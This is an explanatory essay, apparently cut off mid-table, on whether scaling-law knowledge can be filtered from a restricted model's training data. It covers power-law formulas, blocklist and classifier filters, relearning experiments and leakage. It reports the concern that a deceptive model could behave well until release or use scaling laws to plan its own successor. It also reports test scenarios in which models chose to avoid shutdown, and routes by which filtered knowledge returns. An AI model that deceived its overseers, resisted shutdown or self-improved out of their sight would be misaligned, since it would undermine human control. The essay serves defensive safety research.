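# Can scaling-law knowledge be filtered out of a restricted AI model's training data?

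## Scaling laws, restricted models and what counts as removal

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's error from the size of the network, the amount of training data, or the computing power used in training. Companies that build large language models use these formulas to choose a model's size before paying to train it. Some people who work on AI safety would like certain models to know nothing about machine learning, including scaling laws, because an AI system with that knowledge could use it to plan its own improvement. The straightforward way to do this is to remove the relevant text from the training data, but opinions differ on whether that can succeed. Some people think filtering works well enough, some think too much text would get past the filter, and others think the filter hardly matters because a capable model could work out the laws for itself.

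### The formulas

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a short word or part of one. During training, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and code, called the pretraining corpus, and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training reduces the loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, averaged over the text. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of one half, and a loss of 1.94 means about one in seven. Developers measure the computing budget in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

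In January 2020 a team based mostly at OpenAI tied these quantities together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers (the network design behind most current language models) with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Wherever a single factor was holding the model back, the loss followed a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

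L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute used when the developer allocates it optimally, in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The exponents are small, so returns diminish fast. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute multiplies it by about 0.89. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the large constants depend on the method of splitting text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

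They also used the approximation C ≈ 6ND, which nearly everyone has kept, with C now in single operations. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

They advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Developers broadly followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly one token per parameter.

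Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models were far too big for their budgets. They trained over 400 models and fitted one formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), later disputed these values.

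For Gopher, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.05 for size and about 0.25 for data, with a predicted loss of 1.99, so most of the avoidable error came from too little data. A model a quarter of the size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, takes about the same compute to train. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and its predicted loss is 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test they ran. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

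The compute-optimal split of a compute budget between model size and training data is the one that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on 205.1 billion tokens. These estimates give the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Developers now generally fit their own curves instead of using either formula. The 20-token rule accounts only for training compute, but running a popular model can take more compute than training it, so developers often train smaller models on far more data than the rule prescribes. Forecasting from small runs has also spread to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve instead of a power law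 because a pass rate has an upper limit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests that curve and a simpler straight-line version. Both predict well on mathematics up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they do worse on coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's pretraining loss, which the older laws forecast, also predicts how well the model will do under reinforcement learning.

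Both investors and engineers rely on scaling laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says these laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but cautions that they are observed patterns and may break down at larger scales. They also predict only technical measures. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

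### Four layers of knowledge

"Scaling-law knowledge" covers several things, and they differ a good deal in how easily one could remove them.

The outermost layer is the fact that loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow. It can be stated in one sentence without technical terms, and anyone explaining why companies spend so much on data centres is likely to state it. An AI system planning a successor would need only this fact to decide whether scale is worth paying for.

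The scaling curve is a power law, which makes a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes once one subtracts the floor that the loss never goes below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines a scaling law by this floor and an exponent. It adds that slopes differ between experimental regimes, so the law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

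The numerical exponents and constants make up the third layer. They look like the most natural target for a filter because they are specific and easy to search for, but they are probably also the layer a developer needs least. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues put that exponent between 0.46 and 0.50. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls scaling laws partly "investigator-specific" because a different experimental setup can produce a very different trend even with the same corpora and task, so each team has to check for itself.

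The remaining piece is the method of measurement, which a team needs in order to check for itself. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods. First, they fixed a set of model sizes, varied the length of training, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the final losses together.

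Small choices in scaling-law experiments have large effects. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, normally shrinks over a run on a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their runs. Hoffmann and colleagues say this made shorter training look worse than it was and helped produce the advice to build oversized models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws extend to very small models, but appear only when the experimenter has fully tuned each model. Much of this practical knowledge was never published in usable form. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that authors often left out details needed to repeat the work.

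Laboratories keep some results private, so those results are missing from public text. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a transcript of Anthropic's video presenting its share offering to investors. In the video, Anthropic describes its "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train the same model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power achieve what would otherwise take 100. Anthropic calls this an advantage that is hard to replicate. A filter on a public corpus doesn't need to remove these discoveries, because they were never in it. Even if the filter leaked everything public about scaling, the model would still be some way behind its own makers.

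### Why keep a model ignorant

A restricted model is one that its developer deliberately keeps ignorant of some domain, in this case machine learning. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave an early argument for building one in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023). Millidge argues that if a model has goals its makers did not intend, and behaves well only until it is released, it has to know that it is a model in training, how training works, how its situation will differ after release, and what its overseers are looking for. It could not deduce all this from a small or irrelevant body of text, but a corpus drawn from most of the internet contains much of it. Millidge therefore proposes removing from the training data the main forums on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and the machine-learning papers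 on the preprint server arXiv.

Millidge's argument is mainly about deception, and scaling laws would be removed along with everything else. They matter in particular because of self-improvement. An AI system with access to computing power that wanted to train a successor would have to decide how large to make it, how much data to collect and whether the result would be worth the resources. Scaling laws would let it work these out in advance. Gopher gives some idea of what can happen without accurate scaling laws, since a well-funded team with the wrong exponents spent its budget on a model four times too large. AI systems doing such work is no longer a remote prospect. In the transcript that Willison published, Anthropic says it expects its Claude models to find compute multipliers entirely by themselves.

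Developers have so far applied restrictions of this sort when a model is used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers that detect requests for help with frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, and route them to a different model. The stated concern is that such help could speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. Fable 5 still has whatever knowledge of machine learning it gained in training, whereas a restricted model in the sense used here would lack the knowledge needed to help with such requests.

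A restricted model is of little use as an assistant in machine-learning research, including AI safety research. To address this, Millidge proposes training the model without the material, testing whether it is safe, and only then teaching a specialised copy what it needs.

### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure, though its subject was biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers first used a language model to compile a blocklist, a list of words that flag a document for removal or review, from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topic. A program then searched every document in the corpus and passed any with fewer than two listed terms without further review. This step cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents with very little computation.

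The remaining documents can go to a classifier, a small trained model that scores how likely a text is to belong to the unwanted topic. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labelled examples, including ordinary biology texts, so that it would learn to distinguish a dangerous paper from a textbook chapter that uses the same words. The filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. In the last phase of training, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

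A filter's recall is the share of the unwanted text that it catches, and a false positive is a harmless text that it removes. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall but produces more false positives, and no setting avoids this tradeoff. *DETER* (2026) describes how more aggressive filtering removes more of the data that teach both the unwanted skill and the wanted ones. Filtering smaller units of text can reduce the tradeoff. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which suits unwanted passages inside otherwise harmless pages.

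After filtering, the developer trains a model from scratch on the remaining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* after removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for scaling laws, so the evidence from weapons topics applies only by analogy. One obvious difference is vocabulary, since scaling-law terms such as "power law" and "Chinchilla" also appear in text about earthquakes and rodents.

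### Three standards of removal

When someone says that a filter has removed scaling laws from a model, the claim can mean at least three things.

Removal can mean that the text is absent from the training corpus. People can check this by searching what is left or by reading a random sample of it. Current corpora are too large for full certainty, a point that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) makes about harmful material in general.

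Removal can also mean that the model cannot state the result. This can be tested by questioning the model, or more strictly by first training it a little further on the topic to see whether the knowledge comes back. A model can meet this standard even when the filter missed some text, because it may fail to learn a fact that its corpus mentions twice. It can also fail the standard when no relevant text remains, by guessing correctly. For example, it would probably guess yes if asked whether a larger network with more data will predict better, so ignorance of the outermost layer is hard even to test for. A question about the value of β is a much cleaner test.

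In the strictest sense, removal means that the model cannot obtain the result by any route open to it. It might piece the law together from texts that imply it without stating it, such as a table of model sizes and losses. It might derive the form of the curve from general statistics, or train some small networks and measure their losses. It might also read the answer in its prompt or online. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a web search tool fails this standard however thoroughly its training data was filtered. Whether a model meets the standard therefore depends on its tools, time and computing power as much as on its training data, and one that passes as a chatbot could fail as an agent with a cluster of processors.

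People who think filtering works well enough mostly apply the second standard. They accept that some text will remain and ask whether the trained model can use it. Millidge guessed that removing the alignment forums and the machine-learning papers would take out about 80% of the offending material, expected a fair number of documents to get through, and still favoured trying. People who object that too much would get through are applying the first standard. Their objection counts against the second only if the remaining text is enough to learn from. People who say that a capable model could work the laws out anyway are applying the third, so the filter's recall hardly matters to them.

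All three could be right on their own terms, because a filter might miss one document in a hundred, leave a model that answers questions about scaling no better than chance, and still do nothing to stop that model from fitting the curve to a few hundred small training runs. The real disagreements are about how much leftover text it takes to teach a model the law, and how much time and computing power a model trained without the law would need to rediscover it. On the second question, Millidge concedes that a superintelligent AI might infer whatever the filter removed, but considers it highly unlikely that the removal would make little or no difference.

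## The case that filtering works

Millidge posted the argument for filtering on a personal blog on 28 May 2023 and cross-posted it to the forum LessWrong as *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. Under the proposal, a developer would drop whole sources without judging individual documents. One reader objected that this was too blunt to do much good and suggested having GPT-4 search the corpus for a few narrow topics. Millidge agreed that a developer could filter more precisely and described the proposal as the broadest and crudest version that would work.

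Dropping whole sources makes sense only if they hold most of the material. Millidge's figure of about 80% is a guess, and it covers alignment and machine-learning text together. The share for scaling laws alone could be higher or lower. The teams led by Kaplan and Hoffmann published on arXiv, but blogs, news articles and company documents have explained their results many times since. Authors can already mark a post with a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and exclude it. Millidge expects this to fall short, because authors have to choose to use it and few people know about it.

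### What filtering costs

Three of the four objections that Millidge answers concern the drawbacks of filtering. Some safety plans depend on AI systems doing alignment research, which Millidge would assign to the specialised copy described earlier. Millidge would still hide some information from that copy, such as the exact tests that developers use to catch misbehaviour.

Removing machine-learning papers might also make a model worse at reasoning. There is some evidence that training on code helps general reasoning, and research papers could have a similar effect. Millidge would be surprised if removing the alignment forums did any harm, since they are a small part of the corpus, but is less sure about arXiv. If reasoning does suffer, Millidge would accept that for the sake of safety.

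The remaining practical objection is that developers are running short of good text. Millidge finds this one the least convincing. Training sets run to trillions of tokens, and developers already remove pornography and copyrighted material for legal reasons.

Later experiments mostly support Millidge on how much filtering harms general performance and how much computation it takes. In their biology experiment, O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the filtered models still did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. Even the most computationally demanding version of their filter used less than 1% as much computation as the training itself. In a plain-language summary, they write that the small effect on general performance surprised them and moved them towards thinking that developers more often remove too little than too much.

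The experiment closest in subject is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a blocklist to filter out general discussion of AI and menacing non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers replaced the flagged text by repeating documents that had passed, so a run of 500 billion tokens contained 453.5 billion unique tokens. They kept basic knowledge about AI in the corpus, so their model isn't a restricted model in the sense used here. Still, the percentage suggests that a broad filter for AI topics would remove about as much text as the biology filter did.

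Millidge's reply about data shortage looks a little weaker than it did in 2023. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models trained with plenty of computing power and limited data benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor. If developers respond by loosening their quality filters, filtering out a topic will look like more of a sacrifice. But Mohri studied quality filters, and removing a topic that makes up a few per cent of the corpus is still a modest loss.

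Millidge's doubt about arXiv seems better founded. Averages over general tests can hide damage to neighbouring subjects. *DETER* removed medical text, up to 20% of all tokens, and measured the effect on biology separately. In the largest model, filtering raised the loss on correct answers by 0.03 for general exam questions and by 0.44 for biology questions. Machine learning's neighbours are statistics and programming, and programming is a large part of what developers sell. Dropping all machine-learning papers might therefore noticeably weaken a developer's product while barely changing the model's results on a general exam.

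The fourth objection is that a filter will miss some material. Millidge thinks an imperfect filter is still worth having. That depends on how much a model learns from the material the filter misses, which researchers can measure.

### How much a filtered model still knows

To build their blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.3 70B 15,231 of their 24,453 target papers, whose topics serve as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. The model extracted scientific keywords that rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked whether each keyword, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a keyword only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in target papers, which left 6,178 terms. On papers set aside for evaluation, the blocklist caught about 98% of the target papers, but roughly half of the papers it flagged were harmless.

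Their classifier was a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model built for reading text rather than writing it. The researchers had another model rewrite the target papers as lectures, exams and news-style articles, so that the classifier would recognise the content outside a journal. The classifier read each flagged document in chunks, and the researchers removed the document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose such a low threshold because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping dangerous text.

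They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came from a mix with more science. The strict filter used the blocklist alone throughout. The looser filter used the blocklist alone for the first 500 billion tokens and added the classifier for the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Many of the questions could be answered using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and kept 868. They also used a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

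| Training data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strict filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Looser filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Some of that is probably test-taking skill, since most of it disappeared when the options were hidden, and the filtered models then scored about as well as chance. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to exams. They gave a filtered and an unfiltered model the same extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two percentage points, so the gap stayed about the same.

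Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect when they filtered out weapons-related text. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, again with chance at 25%. They describe this drop of 2.9 percentage points as a 33% reduction because it is a third of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The unfiltered model didn't know much to begin with. They found no significant drop in any of the other abilities they tested.

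The same experiment shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The resulting model had slightly more weapons knowledge than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A scaling-law filter could fail in the same way, and nobody would find out until they had trained and tested the model.

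### Whether the knowledge comes back

A model can do badly on a quiz and still hold knowledge that a little more training would bring out. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning their models, or training them further, on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had targeted. The filtered models improved, but after 10,000 steps they still scored below the unfiltered model.

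For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model. This technique scrambles a trained model's internal response to an unwanted topic. A small amount of fine-tuning returned the model's scores to their original level. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo the protection, but it made no difference to the filtered models. This is good evidence that filtering leaves knowledge out and that circuit breaking mostly hides it. O'Brien and colleagues call the result resistance rather than robustness because the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined attacker could continue for longer.

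*DETER* found filtering much easier to undo. Its largest filtered model, with 1.03 billion parameters, matched the unfiltered model after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or about 75,000 words. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, three thousand times as much text was not enough.

The results probably differ because the two experiments measured different things. *DETER* measured the loss on medical text, which falls as soon as a model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested for knowledge of particular facts, and a model can learn to sound like a medical journal long before it learns the journals' findings. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments also differed in model size and subject, but it does mean that how long the ignorance lasts depends on what is measured.

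*DETER* mainly proposes adding active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers took one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the parameters to make medical text less probable. These steps used the most clearly medical of the documents the filter had removed. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was threefold in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, and grew with each increase in size. Filtering whole documents did not become more effective with scale, although *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering single tokens does.

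Suppression could help with text that a filter misses, because the suppressed models also got worse at medical papers and exam questions that had not been used for suppression. But the effect spread a little too far, raising the largest model's loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 with filtering alone. Suppression also slows relearning without making it hard, since relearning still takes only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data.

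These experiments address the concern that an outsider could download a model and retrain it. A developer who keeps a restricted model in-house controls the fine-tuning, so the concern is somewhat different. For that developer, the useful evidence is that filtered models lack the knowledge rather than merely withhold it.

### What filtering cannot prevent

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use knowledge in the prompt, using 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of the target papers. Without the abstract, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

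They point out that a developer could use this by keeping sensitive documents in a database that only trusted users can open. For a model without machine-learning knowledge, that would be simpler than Millidge's specialised copy. The model would lack that knowledge by default, and a safety researcher could give it the relevant papers for a single task.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed part of this on two small models from one of those teams. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of the training documents, and fails for tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. This hypothesis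 fits their results and the earlier ones.

Tice and colleagues found that their filter also changed a tendency. They gave models thousands of scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. But keeping all the data and adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 9%. A developer worried about a model's tendencies would therefore get more from adding text than from removing it. Keeping scaling laws from a model means limiting what it knows, and filtering has a better record at that.

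### How far the results carry over to scaling laws

The exponents and constants of a scaling law are good targets for a filter by O'Brien and colleagues' criterion, because they are precise and come from a fairly small technical literature. The general fact that larger models trained on more data do better is imprecise and appears in many documents, so the biology results don't suggest that a filter could remove it.

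Ambiguous vocabulary is probably manageable. A blocklist built by O'Brien and colleagues' rules would drop "power law" if too many of its occurrences were in papers about earthquakes, and would keep a term like "compute-optimal". The filter acts only on documents with at least two listed terms, so an article about pet chinchillas would stay in the training data even if "chinchilla" were on the list.

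A bigger difficulty is that a scaling law fits in a sentence, whereas WMDP-Bio tests hundreds of separate facts, many of which take some background to understand. Even papers on filtering contain scaling-law knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues give Kaplan's formula for training compute in an appendix, where they use it to calculate how much compute their filter used. *DETER* mentions in its methods section training on about 20 tokens per parameter, following Hoffmann and colleagues. A reader could learn both of these useful facts from papers about biology and medicine. Removing all machine-learning papers from arXiv would remove these two instances, but the same sentences could appear in any article that explains how developers plan a training run.

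A good average test score means less if only one fact matters. If a model either has learned the answer to a question or picks at random among four options, a score of 43% means it has learned about 24% of the answers, and a score of 34% means about 12%. By that estimate, O'Brien and colleagues' looser filter halved the model's knowledge. That is a real gain in biology, because someone building a weapon needs many facts and would keep running into the missing ones. But if the one fact that matters is the ratio of tokens to parameters, halving has no clear meaning, and an average over hundreds of questions could look excellent whether or not the model had learned the ratio.

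The forum post *on excluding dangerous information from training*, which is concerned with risks such as hacking, argues that a filter can miss some documents and still work because models need many examples to learn anything. That is a good argument for obscure facts. A filter that catches 98% of the relevant documents would leave about one copy of a fact that appears in 50 documents, but about 1,000 copies of a rule of thumb that appears in 50,000. The real catch rate for scaling laws would probably be lower than 98%, since O'Brien and colleagues measured theirs largely on scientific papers devoted to the topic, and a passing mention may contain only one listed term.

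Scaling-law knowledge would also be much easier to put back than biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of good data to hold attackers back, and note that the biology papers and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to assemble. The main papers on scaling laws are free and easy to find. Even those papers would hardly be necessary, because a user could accidentally include the rule in a prompt while asking for help with something else.

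The method of measuring scaling laws looks much more like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed than the formula does. It consists of many separate details, most of them in technical papers and few of them repeated often. A well-filtered model might be able to recite "20 tokens per parameter" but have seen almost nothing in training about how to check whether the ratio holds for its own data. The method could be more valuable than the formula to an AI system planning a successor, since a formula from a flawed experiment can mislead, as Kaplan and colleagues' did.

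The case for filtering is therefore strongest for the method of measurement, reasonable for the exact constants, and weak for the widely repeated rules of thumb. A direct test would have to score these three kinds of knowledge separately. Researchers would train one model on a full corpus and another on a filtered one, then ask both for the constants in open-ended questions. They would also ask both to plan a scaling experiment and find the errors in another. They could then fine-tune each model on a handful of scaling-law papers and see how quickly the gap between them closed. The computing contract that covered all of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs cost $476,000, so a well-funded laboratory or a government institute could afford such a test.

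## The case that too much text would slip through

The main argument against filtering is that scaling results, unlike the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed, now appear almost anywhere AI is discussed, often in pages about something else.

### Where scaling results appear

Wikipedia is a small, tidy source that is part of many pretraining corpora. It has an article on neural scaling laws, which any reasonable filter would remove. But the results also appear in its biography of Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 paper. Most of that page covers his career in theoretical physics and the founding of Anthropic, but one sentence contains the whole outermost layer of scaling-law knowledge, the finding that language models steadily improve with their size and with the data and compute used to train them.

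Hilberg's hypothesis is an idea from quantitative linguistics. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed that each further character of a text adds less new information as the text gets longer, with the decline roughly following a power law. The article on the hypothesis compares this with neural scaling laws and mentions that a language model's loss follows power laws in data, parameters and compute. Someone reading about linguistics therefore learns the shape of the curve and the three quantities it depends on.

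Sorting articles by topic would probably miss both pages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from Wikipedia using the site's automatic topic labels, and gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. Under that scheme, Kaplan's page would probably count as biography or physics, and Hilberg's as linguistics or mathematics. A blocklist would do better, since both pages use the term "scaling law", but it would remove a physicist's biography and a linguistics article because of a sentence or two in each.

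Like the papers on filtering biology and medicine, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) mentions scaling results in passing. The team trained models to predict share returns from news, and they cite both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams in support of the view that their models' weaknesses are mostly a matter of scale. Documentation can also reveal common practice without discussing it. The page for Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public corpus of web text, mentions test models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens, which is 15 tokens per parameter.

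Blogs, course notes and news articles repeat the same scaling results for general readers, and company material such as Anthropic's investor video touches on them too. Code and configuration files contain them as default settings.

Other language models can also add scaling-law knowledge to the training data. Developers now train on a good deal of synthetic text, and a model that knows the scaling laws can mention them in anything it writes. Even models that are only supposed to transcribe text can add information to it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on English text from before 1931, most of which had to be transcribed from scanned pages. Modern AI transcription systems made fewer errors than older ones, but they sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. A developer of a restricted model would therefore have to filter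 the data again after every step in which another model had written or processed it.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often scaling results occur in a public corpus. Search tools such as infini-gram can count an exact phrase across trillions of tokens, but the obvious phrases are poor indicators of whether a text contains scaling results.

### Why words are poor markers

Physicists use "scaling law" for quantities that behave alike at different sizes. Biologists use it for the relation between an animal's mass and its metabolic rate, and researchers who study cities use it for how wages or patents grow with population. "Scaling" alone is even more ambiguous. Wikipedia's list of its meanings includes neural networks, dental cleaning, the preparation of fish, the clearing of loose rock after blasting and a village in North Yorkshire.

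A classifier that reads the surrounding text can handle most of this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford point out that "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the context, so their classifier looks at the text on both sides of each token. A similar classifier should have little trouble telling text about neural networks from text about fish.

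Text that contains a result without naming it is much harder to find. For example, the training script of nanochat, an open-source project for building a small chatbot, has used a default of 10.5 training tokens per parameter. A filter would have to pick out that number from a file of ordinary code that need not mention scaling laws, Chinchilla or compute-optimal training. A reader who understood the variable's name would still learn roughly how much data to use. Rathi and Radford acknowledge the general problem. Their classifier looks for text that contains the unwanted knowledge, which isn't quite the same as text that improves the unwanted skill, so it could miss some influential passages that don't look relevant.

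O'Brien and colleagues' two-term rule would help with the fish but not with the default setting. Any rule strict enough to catch unnamed results would have to flag most training scripts and a large share of other code.

### How errors add up

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, and 100,000 of them contain something useful about scaling laws. Suppose also that the developer can raise the filter's recall only by accepting ten times as many false positives at each step.

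| Filter recall | Relevant documents that survive | Harmless documents removed (assumed rate) | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 0.1% | about 1 million |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1% | about 10 million |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10% | about 100 million |

The assumed losses aren't especially pessimistic, since O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter removed more than 8% of the documents. At 99% recall, the imaginary filter removes about 100 harmless documents for every relevant one. Relevant documents are so rare that even a small error rate on the other billion means most of what the filter removes is harmless. About half of the documents the biology blocklist caught were harmless, and that share would be much higher on a corpus where only one document in 10,000 was relevant.

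Losing a random 1% of a corpus does little harm, but the filter would mostly remove documents that resemble discussions of scaling laws, such as statistics lessons, physics papers, programming guides and business news about AI. *DETER* found the same kind of damage to neighbouring subjects.

It would also be very hard to check that a filter had achieved 99% recall. About one in 990,000 of the remaining documents would be relevant, so a random sample of 10,000 would have roughly a 1% chance of containing one. The practical alternative is to test the filter on documents already known to be relevant. This probably overestimates recall, because people building such a test set will think of papers and tutorials before they think of default settings.

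Whether 1,000 surviving documents matter depends on how often a model must see a fact to learn it. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, provides some evidence that scattered fragments can be enough. Rathi and Radford recount that its developers trained it on English documents, a small fraction of which quoted a French phrase or sentence, and it learned some basic French. The corpus was large, so it contained many of these quotations. French is therefore a better comparison for something many documents mention, such as the 20-token rule, than for an obscure exponent.

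There is also some evidence that leaks are more serious in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to change a model's behaviour. An attack needed roughly the same number of planted documents as models grew, even though the larger models were trained on far more ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models need more accurate filters for the same protection. The comparison may overstate the danger, because attackers write their documents to affect the model, unlike someone who mentions model size in passing.

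### What leaked into historical models

Historical models, which are language models trained only on text from before a chosen date, provide the closest thing to a test of removing such a scattered subject. Their training data should contain nothing about later events, whatever the topic, but traces of those events can turn up in any document.

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions, with a cutoff at the end of 1930. They first removed documents that contained anachronistic sequences of words. Yet when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie gave Franklin Roosevelt's name and listed several laws he had signed, with some of the dates wrong. A model might have predicted his presidency, since he was already governor of New York in 1930, but it could hardly have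 predicted the names of the laws.

An earlier version with 7 billion parameters already showed knowledge of Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one also showed knowledge of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This fits the concern that bigger models learn more from the same leaks, though it is only one comparison. Levine and colleagues mention that later text can get in through modern documents with the wrong date and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Such a footnote is much like the sentence about language models in Kaplan's biography.

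Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured leakage more systematically. They trained TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. They then took events from Wikipedia's timelines and asked several historical models to explain each event and give its year. Under the strict standard, the answer had to give the right year and add something correct to the question's description. The relaxed standard didn't require the right year. The table shows results for one of the two chat versions of TypewriterLM.

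| Model | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, relaxed | Events after cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
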